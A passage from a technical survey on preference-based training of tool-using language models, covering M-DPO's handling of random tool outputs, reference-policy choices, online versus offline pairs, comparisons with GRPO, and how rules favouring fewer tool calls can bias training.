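Xiong and colleagues also bound the size of the luck term. With probability at least 0.9, it is no larger than

$$4\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

where σ_k² is the variance of the value *V_{k+1}* over the outputs that the tool might return. If every call has the same variance, 16 calls allow four times as much bias as one. What counts is the variation in value, not in wording. A page that shows different advertisements on every visit does no harm if the model would do equally well with any version.

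### Which tools meet the condition

A code interpreter usually prints the same result when it runs the same program with the same inputs, and Xiong and colleagues rely on this. The exceptions are programs that use random numbers, the clock or the internet, and programs that run close to a time limit. Their setup makes the problem with random numbers slightly worse because every call reruns all the earlier code and returns only the output of the latest piece, so a variable drawn at random may no longer have the value shown in an earlier output. This probably matters little for school mathematics, but it could matter for simulations.

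Live web search doesn't meet the condition, since rankings change and pages go offline, so this derivation doesn't cover WebThinker's training on web searches. Two attempts made a few minutes apart will often get much the same results, so the bias may be small on most questions and large on the few where a page fails to load. A developer could meet the condition by storing search results and always returning the same page for the same query, but the model would then train on a web that never changes.

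A language model used as a tool does not meet the condition if it samples its replies. Xiong and colleagues give messages from another language model as an example of where their loss is biased. Always choosing the most probable token would remove most of the randomness. The derivation also assumes that the tool stays the same, but in WebThinker's Deep Web Explorer the model being trained writes the search summaries, so each update changes the tool along with the policy.

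For tools with random outputs, Xiong and colleagues propose training a value network, a second model that estimates *V_k*. Developers could then estimate the luck in each trajectory by sampling and add the difference in luck between the two attempts to the margin inside the loss. In the search example, this would add 0.64, leaving the log-ratios to account for only 0.36. Xiong and colleagues did not implement this method, and they concede that it would make DPO less distinct from conventional reinforcement learning.

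Later work has come close to this but has not done it. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) sketches a preference method with random transitions and long-term values, but implements only the version for single responses. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains a network to estimate values turn by turn, but uses it in reinforcement learning. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the values cancel, as in M-DPO, when transitions are deterministic.

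Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) avoid the second network in *ShiQ*. They train on single scored trajectories instead of pairs, and compute the values from the model's own logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities. Their main derivation assumes deterministic transitions, and they add in a footnote that the results generally hold for random ones too. That may be true of the equations, but the training loss is a squared error, so if each tool call has only one sampled output, the expected loss also includes the variance of the value that follows. The method would probably need a further correction for tools with random outputs.

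### Results in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues first fine-tuned each of four models on up to 510,000 demonstrations of solving problems with Python. They then ran three rounds of M-DPO, each on a different third of 60,000 questions. In every round they sampled 30 attempts per question and paired a random correct attempt with a random wrong one, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, then on MATH:

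| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are useful only for comparing training methods. M-DPO beats unmasked DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance, but their consistency across four models is good evidence that masking helps. Unmasked DPO still improved every model, perhaps partly because the tool outputs were short. When code failed, the interpreter returned only the error message, typically fewer than 20 tokens. Web pages are much longer, so leaving them unmasked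 could do more damage.

Repeated fine-tuning on correct attempts alone took Gemma-1.1-it-7B only to 79.2 and 47.3, which suggests that the wrong attempts were useful too. But M-DPO seems to have made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, rather than teaching them to solve new kinds of problem. When Xiong and colleagues gave the models many tries per question and counted a question as solved if any try succeeded, M-DPO's advantage over the fine-tuned model disappeared beyond about 16 tries.

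### A fixed or an updated reference policy

When training runs for several rounds, the developer has to choose a reference policy for each round. The reference can stay fixed at the initial model π₀, in which case the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards π₀. It can also be updated each round to the model from the previous round, as in WebThinker.

The difference is easy to calculate if every round reaches its ideal solution. With a fixed reference, every round aims at the same policy, π₀ tilted by exp(*r*/β). With an updated one, each round tilts the result of the last, so after *T* rounds

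$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{T\, r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore aim at the same policy as a single round with β = 0.033.

Xiong and colleagues tried both choices on Gemma-1.1-it-7B, with three rounds each:

| Reference policy | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
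| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |

The updated reference model did better at every β tested. Xiong and colleagues suggest that staying close to the initial model is less useful in mathematics than in chat, because checking the final answer is more reliable than using a learned estimate of what people prefer.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a fixed reference with β = 0.1 restrains the model about three times as strongly by the end. A fixed reference with β = 0.033 would have been a better control, but the paper reports no such run. The stronger restraint also may not fully explain the result. Both versions have the same reference policy in the first round, after which M-DPO scored 81.5 and 49.1. The version with a fixed reference finished below both scores, so its later rounds seem to have made it worse, which a stronger pull towards the initial model doesn't obviously explain.

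Updating the reference also has drawbacks. Xiong and colleagues expect a model that moves further from its starting point to forget more of its other abilities, but they tested only mathematics. They also saw the model's attempts become less varied during training, as the share of correct ones rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. This makes useful pairs harder to find. The loss of variety was worse with a very small β of 0.01, where the model improved the most in the first round but little afterwards.

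To keep the attempts varied, they took 20 of the 30 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, the final scores were 83.1 and 49.5, and the MATH score stopped improving in the third round. The 1.7-point drop on MATH is fairly large for such a small change, though it comes from one run.

Increasing the number of attempts per question from 6 to 12 improved the final scores, but increasing it from 12 to 30 added little for 2.5 times as much sampling. In the first round, the model found a correct solution to 60% of the questions with 6 attempts, 83% with 12, and 92.5% with 30. The final scores were 82.0 and 49.2 with 6 attempts, 83.5 and 51.2 with 12, and 83.9 and 51.2 with 30.

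### Other losses for multi-step tasks

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that ordinary DPO doesn't suit tasks with several steps, because the normalising factor *Z* depends on the state and no longer cancels. This objection holds for tools with random outputs, but it is too strong for deterministic tools, where the derivation above shows that the factors from the intermediate steps do cancel.

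Their loss, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in the policy itself. *Z* is then the same for all states. To cancel it between attempts with different numbers of steps, they also normalise by length. The result is the M-DPO loss with a weight on each step. Counting steps from *t* = 0 in an attempt with *T* steps, the weight is

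$$\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1 - \gamma^{T-t})}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and four steps, the weights are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07, so the first step counts about 15 times as much as the last. This helps when losing attempts end in long stretches of repetition, but it would be a poor choice for a task in which the decisive mistake tends to come late.

In tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks with deliberately noisy data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons. Its average lead was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest difference, 0.041, was in DPO's favour. DMPO's advantage was clearer when the losing attempts were long, where DPO's performance fell quickly and DMPO's did not. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-step environments,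 and they call theirs a good approximation.

*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) adapts DMPO to conversations in which a model uses tools. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) keeps the plain sum over the model's own tokens, partly because DPO allows collecting attempts and training on them to happen on different machines. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) weights turns by content instead of position, giving more weight to those that matter most, so that training penalises the key mistakes in a failed attempt and mostly leaves its correct turns alone.

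Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, build preference pairs during training. The current model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt's score is its correctness minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. They pair the best attempt with the worst. Their loss matches similar steps in the two attempts, compares each matched pair of steps as DPO would, and averages the results. They report better accuracy than a reinforcement learning method on four benchmarks.

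The theory behind this loss is weaker. Truong and colleagues describe the tool as random but start from the formula that reweights whole trajectories, including the tool outputs. Matching steps adds another problem, because DPO's normalising factor cancels only if both responses follow the same context, and two similar steps from different attempts usually don't. If one attempt has already reached the answer and the other is far from it, that difference still affects the comparison. The method may work well in practice, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

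Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid both problems by comparing only single actions from the same state. The preferred action comes from an expert's trajectory. The dispreferred action is the most probable wrong one among four that the current model proposes, and the program never executes it. Both actions follow the same tool outputs and the loss includes nothing that happens afterwards, so neither action can gain an advantage by luck. Chen and Yuille also keep long actions from dominating by dividing β by the square root of the longer action's length. A pair whose longer action has 100 tokens therefore gets half the β of a pair whose longer action has 25.

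They fix the reference policy after initial fine-tuning and refresh the dispreferred actions every round. On τ-bench's retail tasks, which simulate customer service, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% over three runs, compared with 21.7% after fine-tuning alone and 40.0% with GRPO. A fixed reference can therefore work well in this setting, though the training also includes an SFT loss on the expert's actions. The method also needs expert trajectories, which a model learning only from its own attempts doesn't have.

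## Fresh data, the number of rounds, and reinforcement learning as the alternative

Chen and Yuille call their method offline, even though the current model supplies new dispreferred actions in every round. Li and colleagues refresh WebThinker's pairs on the same schedule and call it online. In this literature, "online" can mean any of three schedules:

- New pairs once per round. The model attempts all the questions, trains on the resulting pairs, and only then makes new attempts.
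- New pairs every few steps. A copy of the model generates attempts while the original trains, and the copy receives the latest parameters after every *s* updates.
- New pairs at every step. Here *s* is 1, so each update uses attempts by the latest model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call training with new pairs every few steps "semi-online". In offline DPO, the copy of the model that generates the responses never receives new parameters.

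Most tool-use systems, including WebThinker, Tool-Light, iTool and M-DPO, refresh their preference pairs once per round. *ToolBrain* (2025), a software framework for training models to use tools, does so for each question. It runs the model several times, scores the attempts, computes the DPO loss on preferred and dispreferred responses, and updates the model. *Davinci-Tool* and Yamada et al. used self-generated pairs offline, training only on attempts that the model had made before DPO began.

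### Why fresh pairs should help

The argument for fresh pairs has three premises:

1. As the model changes, its old attempts stop resembling what it now writes.
2. Training on old attempts then corrects mistakes that the model no longer makes.
3. Sampling from the updated model uncovers mistakes that the old attempts don't contain.

Training on long trajectories almost certainly changes what the model writes. If it has lowered a rejected trajectory's log-ratio to −20, the model is now about 500 million times less likely to write that exact text. This figure exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the model was never likely to write the same long text twice and can repeat an old mistake in new words. The success rate is a better measure of that change. In Xiong and colleagues' training, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% to 76% over three rounds, so many of the first round's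 failures were no longer typical.

Many passes over the same pairs can lower the DPO loss without teaching the model anything that carries over to new questions. DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the model learns a pair, so mastered pairs should have little effect, but the loss never quite reaches zero, and the model can keep lowering it by memorising the pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this on chat data with randomly flipped labels. The model trained with DPO memorised the random labels, while a separate preference model built on the same language model couldn't and did no better than guessing.

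Chen and Yuille varied how many times they refreshed the sampled mistakes, from zero to five, on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool calls. Their 2-billion-parameter model benefited from several refreshes and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more slowly, without a clear decline. The 9-billion-parameter model performed best after the first set of sampled mistakes, and later sets added almost nothing. Chen and Yuille suggest that a larger model's first mistakes are already close to the ones that matter. The 9-billion-parameter model also had little room to improve, since it scored 92.2% before preference training.

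### Controlled comparisons of offline and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best test of the whole argument, although their models used no tools. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat requests, where a reward model scored the replies. Every version had the same starting model, questions and source of labels. For mathematics, the table gives the percentage of correct answers. For chat, it gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and an adjustment for length:

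| Training | New parameters for the generating copy | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
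| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Fresh data helped in both settings, by about 3 to 5 points in mathematics and by 25 or more in chat. Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step in mathematics, but in chat it left training too unstable to use. Each mathematics score averages 50 answers per problem, which removes most of the sampling noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

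The mathematics result is encouraging for systems that refresh once per round. At the chat experiment's rate of about 32 requests per step, 100 steps would cover about 3,200 questions, roughly the size of WebThinker's initial collection. If the mathematics result carries over to tool use, a round of that size may be short enough to get most of the benefit of fresh data.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that fresh attempts are only part of the reason iterative DPO does well. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on chat data, with a "golden" reward model standing in for human taste. Offline DPO learned directly from the labelled pairs. For iterative DPO, they first trained a separate preference model on the same pairs, then used it to rank the policy's new replies in each of three rounds. They measured win rates against the untrained model's replies and against the preferred replies in the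 data, and averaged the two:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 2.67 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |

Zhang, Zhou and Cai's own method, DP3O, trains on the original pairs without sampling new replies, but partly replaces each label with the preference model's estimate of how likely the preference is. This closes half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, so a good part of iterative DPO's advantage seems to come from the preference model. They describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it is almost 5 points behind.

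Their explanation can't account for the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found, because in that study the same program or reward model labelled the pairs for every version. The explanation also matters less for tool use when a program checks the answers, since the labels on offline pairs are then as reliable as those on online pairs.

Fresh data can make results worse when the labels are unreliable. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 45% of the original labels, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6 and iterative DPO's to 11.3, because the badly trained preference model mislabeled the new replies in every round. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still led, by 54.4 to 49.1. The same problem could arise in research reports and other open-ended tasks, where a judge with consistent biases would pass them on to each new set of pairs.

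There is little controlled evidence from tool use. The Search-E1 and WebThinker results described earlier both favour fresh attempts, but Search-E1 doesn't use DPO, and WebThinker's online version may have done better only because it had more training. The evidence for fresh pairs therefore comes mostly from work on mathematics and chat.

### More rounds can make a model worse

Tool-Light provides the clearest results on the number of rounds in tool use. Chen and colleagues repeated the second stage of DPO up to five times, sampling new attempts from the current model in each loop. The scores are averages over the same ten datasets as before:

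| Loops | Average score | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 56.1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 0.36 |

The difference between one loop and two is negligible. After five loops, the model scored 54.1, down from 58.0 after two and 2.5 points below Tool-Star, the baseline that the two-loop model had beaten. Efficiency, the average score per tool call, fell from 0.44 to 0.36. With the same number of calls, the lower score would have reduced efficiency only to about 0.41, so the later models probably made more calls for each correct answer, which is the opposite of what Tool-Light aims for.

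Chen and colleagues suggest that early loops produce plenty of useful pairs and later loops produce fewer, and that the model may overfit to the training questions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require counting the useful pairs in each loop and comparing the model's progress on training questions with its progress on new ones. The ranking rules could also be a cause, because in every loop they favor the longest correct attempt on hard questions. More loops could therefore keep making the model's work longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

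Training can run out of useful pairs as the model becomes more consistent. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, three attempts include both a right and a wrong answer only 14% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the model's next-token entropy fell sharply in mathematics under every schedule with fresh data, with both DPO and GRPO. They tried adding a term to the loss to keep entropy up, but couldn't find a reliable way to keep entropy stable.

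In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran more rounds without a decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 mathematics problems, pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. The model often wrote Python code to check its work, but nothing ran the code, so this result also comes from mathematics without tools.

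Even here, progress had nearly stopped after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied, from 0.7 to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last. They credit the later gains to this variety, though some of the improvement might have occurred at a constant temperature. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where they also updated a reward model between rounds, the average score rose from 56.7 to 62.7, 64.0 and 65.8 over three rounds, with about two-thirds of the gain coming in the first.

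Using new questions in each round might delay the decline. Xiong and colleagues used a different third of their questions in each round, and their results were still improving in round three, whereas Tool-Light reused the same questions every round. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether new questions help. A developer can at least test the model after every round on questions kept out of training, and stop when the score falls.

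### The cost of sampling

Fresh pairs require new attempts, and generating them can take longer than training. Tu and colleagues spent 2 to 2.5 hours sampling and one hour training in each round on four A800 GPUs. Tool use adds time spent waiting for searches, web pages and code.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, counted the arithmetic operations, rather than the hours, needed to train Llama-3-8B with online DPO on chat data. Generating pairs for every question and training on all of them took 19.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Generating all the pairs but training on only 30% of them took about 11 × 10¹⁸, which implies that sampling and labelling accounted for roughly a third of the operations in the full run. This share is lower than in Tu and colleagues' timings partly because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU's capacity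 poorly, so it takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations.

Their method, DOTA, saves on both by choosing questions before generating any answers:

1. It groups similar questions into clusters and samples a few questions from one cluster at a time.
2. It generates a pair for each sampled question and scores it by log π(*y_l*) − log π(*y_w*), which is high if the model finds the dispreferred response much more probable than the preferred one.
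3. It returns more often to clusters with high scores, while still trying clusters it has rarely sampled.

With 30% of the questions, DOTA used 6.0 × 10¹⁸ operations and averaged 42.8 over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for training on all the questions and 39.3 for training on a random 30%. Choosing questions well can therefore reduce the computation needed for online DPO by more than two-thirds.

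However, the score might work badly for tool use. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so a pair tends to score highly when the preferred response is long and the dispreferred one is short. This could fill the training data with pairs that favour long attempts with many tool calls. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would reduce this bias but also change which questions DOTA selects.

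Refreshing the generating copy less often also saves time, because all its attempts between updates can run in parallel and training doesn't have to wait for each one. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this would suit models with long, slow trajectories, but they didn't test it on such models.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

In Lanchantin and colleagues' main comparisons, online DPO did at least as well as GRPO in mathematics and chat. The two methods scored within a point of each other in mathematics, and DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. Tu and colleagues' DPO model averaged 48.2 across five mathematics benchmarks, close to two models trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems, SimpleRL-Zero at 48.8 and PURE-VR at 47.7. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points.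 The SimpleRL-Zero score comes from its developers' own report, not from a test under the same conditions.

The difference in hardware was much larger. Tu and colleagues needed about a day on four A800 GPUs, while PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 H100s. Each project chose its own training length and software, so the figures show that DPO can take little compute but don't measure how much less it needs than reinforcement learning.

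Chen and Yuille made one of the few direct comparisons on tool tasks. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with several methods, using the same expert trajectories and three runs per method. ETO is an earlier method that applies DPO to whole trajectories, whereas their Agentic-DPO compares single actions. Each cell gives the score on StableToolBench, then on the multi-turn retail tasks of τ-bench:

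| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 / 18.0 | 65.2 / 20.4 | 78.5 / 21.7 |
| ETO | 85.3 / 28.5 | 88.5 / 32.6 | 92.5 / 20.9 |
| GRPO | 85.0 / 32.1 | 86.4 / 35.4 | 88.6 / 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 / 35.2 | 91.3 / 38.5 | 94.1 / 41.4 |

Whole-trajectory DPO matched or beat GRPO on StableToolBench but scored lower on τ-bench at every model size. With the largest model, it also scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on τ-bench. This is what one would expect from the credit assignment problem, since a single label gives less information about each decision in a long conversation. Comparing single actions avoided the problem but required an expert to supply the preferred action.

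The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, which had only four attempts per question. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of four contain only successes or only failures, which give GRPO no training signal. Chen and Yuille give this as the reason for its weak results on StableToolBench. Larger groups would have helped but required more compute. Agentic-DPO also trained on the same decisions written in several formats. Adding these variations to ordinary fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 78.5 to 92.2 on StableToolBench, so they may explain much of Agentic-DPO's lead there. They explain little on τ-bench, where they raised the score only from 21.7 to 23.8.

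Chen and colleagues also report that Tool-Light outperforms most baselines trained with GRPO. For two of these, ToRL and ReTool, they compared Tool-Light with a model trained to imitate the reinforcement learning model's trajectories, not with the reinforcement learning model itself, so the result isn't a test of DPO against GRPO.

Chen and Yuille found that a training step on τ-bench took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with ordinary fine-tuning, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO, which needs new multi-turn attempts for every update. Agentic-DPO's steps are this short because it samples single actions and never executes them. WebThinker's recipe samples whole trajectories with working tools, so it would lose much of this speed advantage, although it can still sample separately from training.

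### Stability and graded rewards

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning but not reliably more stable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. Divergence became less common when they increased epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps updates from becoming too large when gradients are tiny. In mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed could make responses collapse to very short ones and reduce accuracy. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. In Chen and Yuille's tests with the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, ETO's scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across runs, compared with 2.5 for GRPO and 3.5 for Agentic-DPO.

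Reinforcement learning can also use the size of a reward, while DPO uses only which of two attempts is preferred. The reward from the earlier section gives a correct answer 1 minus 0.05 for each tool call and a wrong answer −1. Suppose two attempts are correct, with two and five calls, and two are wrong. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.08, +0.92, −1.00 and −1.00. This makes both correct attempts more probable and reinforces the one with two calls slightly more.

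GRPO can exaggerate small differences in reward, however, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four attempts are correct, one using two tool calls and the other three using five each. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.75, but the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the earlier example where two of eight answers were right. Training therefore discourages a correct attempt with three extra calls as strongly as it discouraged a wrong answer in that example. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, which would give much smaller advantages here, +0.11 and −0.04.

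Adding rewards together also lets a model trade correctness for efficiency. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO on the plain sum of the correctness and efficiency rewards with a method that treats correctness as the primary objective. WebThinker's ranking rules already put correctness first.

### Practice in 2026

Recent work on tool use mostly builds on reinforcement learning. *ToolOPD* (2026), for example, uses GRPO to learn the task from rewards and adds guidance from a teacher model to help with credit assignment. NVIDIA also chose reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Nano (see the section on invented tools). DPO is still used, but mainly as one of several training stages, as in *Thomson*.

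One reason for this preference is exploration. Despite their good results, Tu and colleagues expect DPO to explore too little to keep improving over long training runs. Chen and Yuille note a similar limit in their own method, which compares actions only in situations that an expert has reached. DPO on a model's own trajectories does not have that limit, but it still cannot learn to solve a question until at least one attempt succeeds.

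## Calling tools too often and too seldom

A model that rarely calls a tool produces few successful attempts that use it, so it can learn little from training on its own attempts about when the tool helps. A model that calls tools constantly makes needless calls, which waste time and money and fill the context with text that may distract from the question. A developer has to decide which calls are needed before correcting either fault.

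### What makes a call needed

Whether a question requires a tool depends on the model, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) test each model separately in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They define a tool as necessary for a question if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without tools.

Whether a model needs a tool also depends on how reliable its answer has to be. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time on its own. Cheng and colleagues' test requires ten correct answers in a row, so it would have an 89% chance of classifying the question as needing a tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* calls a question simple if the model gets it right in at least half of eight attempts, so it would almost certainly classify the same question as simple. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would lead to opposite preference pairs.

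Cheng and colleagues gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table gives needless and missed calls as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Arithmetic, needless | Arithmetic, missed | TruthfulQA, needless | TruthfulQA, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
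| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Their strict definition makes missed calls look more common and needless ones rarer, but it can't explain the differences between models. Qwen3-8B mostly overuses the calculator, while the smallest Llama model skips it on three-quarters of the problems where the model needs it. Training that only discourages calls would help Qwen3-8B with arithmetic and harm the Llama model.

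A model can also need help that the tool doesn't provide. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need from utility (how much the call improves the answer) and affordability (whether the improvement justifies the cost). *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* expresses the last two as a condition for calling a tool:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\big(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}}\big)$$

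Here *R* is the value of a correct answer, *C* is the cost of each option, and λ sets how much cost matters. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05, the call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. If calls are free, any improvement is enough.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities with and without web search. Search improved 44% of the 350 answers that had been weak without it, but made 32% of the 150 good ones worse. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because they sorted the answers by a single noisy score. *ToolGate* (2026) reports similar results for models that work with images. It compares the answers a model would give just before and just after a call. Of the calls, 11.8% corrected a wrong answer, 9.9% made a right answer wrong, and the rest left correctness unchanged. This comparison may undervalue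 calls that help only after a later step.

### When fewer calls mean a less reliable habit

When two attempts are correct, WebThinker prefers the one with fewer tool calls. This may be harmful because a single correct attempt is weak evidence of how often the same approach works.

Suppose a model has two habits on some type of question. With one call it succeeds 60% of the time, and with three calls 90% of the time. Draw one attempt of each kind independently:

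| One-call attempt | Three-call attempt | Probability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 54% | One call |
| Correct | Wrong | 6% | One call |
| Wrong | Correct | 36% | Three calls |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | No pair |

The rule selects the one-call attempt in 60% of draws and the three-call attempt in 36%, so it favours the less reliable approach. A rule based on correctness alone would select the three-call attempt six times as often as the one-call attempt.

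To find the threshold, let *p* be the success rate with fewer calls and *q* the success rate with more. The shorter attempt wins whenever it is correct, which has probability *p*. The longer one wins only if it is correct and the shorter one is wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The rule therefore favours fewer calls on average when

$$p > (1-p)\,q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

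With *q* = 0.9, the threshold is about 47%, and it would rise only to 50% if three calls always succeeded. So the rule favours the shorter habit whenever that habit works more than half the time, however often the longer one works.

DPO can greatly amplify this modest lead. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to wins of 60 to 36 gives a score gap of log(60/36), about 0.51. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the one-call habit by *e*^5.1, about 165. A model that had used each habit half the time would almost always make one call, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%. This calculation treats each habit as a single response and assumes that the model can't predict which attempts will succeed. Real training would usually stop well before this point.

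The rule especially discourages checking. If a model is right 90% of the time without checking its answer and 95% of the time with a check, the unchecked attempt wins 90% of comparisons between the two and the checked one wins 9.5%.

People don't clearly share the preference for fewer calls either. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of efficient task completion, annotators compared 22 pairs of trajectories that differed only in the number of tool calls, and their votes split 11 to 11. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, but others checked whether a plan was feasible or still met the user's constraints. With only 22 pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate preference in either direction.

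### Ways to repair the rule

More attempts would make the comparison more reliable. With ten attempts of each kind in the example above, the three-call habit would produce more correct answers about 92% of the time, and the one-call habit would do so less than 3% of the time. But this takes 20 attempts instead of two, and a model may rarely make one kind of attempt on its own. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) solves part of this problem in reinforcement learning by disabling tools in a set number of attempts at each question, which shows how well the model does without them.

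Another option is to prefer fewer calls only on easy questions. *AdaTIR* (2026) does this by penalising extra calls only in correct attempts at questions where most of the group's attempts succeed. But it is hard to measure which questions are easy. If half the attempts in the example use one call and half use three, overall accuracy is 75%, so the question might count as easy even though attempts with one call fail 40% of the time. Accuracy with fewer calls, or none, is the better test of whether a question is easy.

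*Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, tests a rule that discourages calls only after *K* of the *N* attempts without the tool have succeeded. If a model guesses correctly 20% of the time, at least one of eight guesses will be right 83% of the time, but at least four will be right only 6% of the time. Requiring several successes therefore prevents a lucky guess from making the tool look unnecessary. Tool-Light instead protects hard questions by preferring correct attempts with long reasoning.

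A developer can also include a penalty for each call in the reward. In the reward described earlier, a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per call and a wrong answer earns −1. The average reward is then 0.17 with one call and 0.67 with three, so reinforcement learning would favour three calls.

But the same per-call penalty changes none of the labels in the table when DPO uses single pairs. When both attempts are correct, the one-call attempt scores 0.95 and the three-call attempt 0.85, so the shorter attempt still wins. The penalty matters only if the developer averages the scores of several attempts before choosing a winner. A cruder fix is to discard some of the pairs in which both attempts are correct. In this example, keeping fewer than 56% of them would favour three calls overall.

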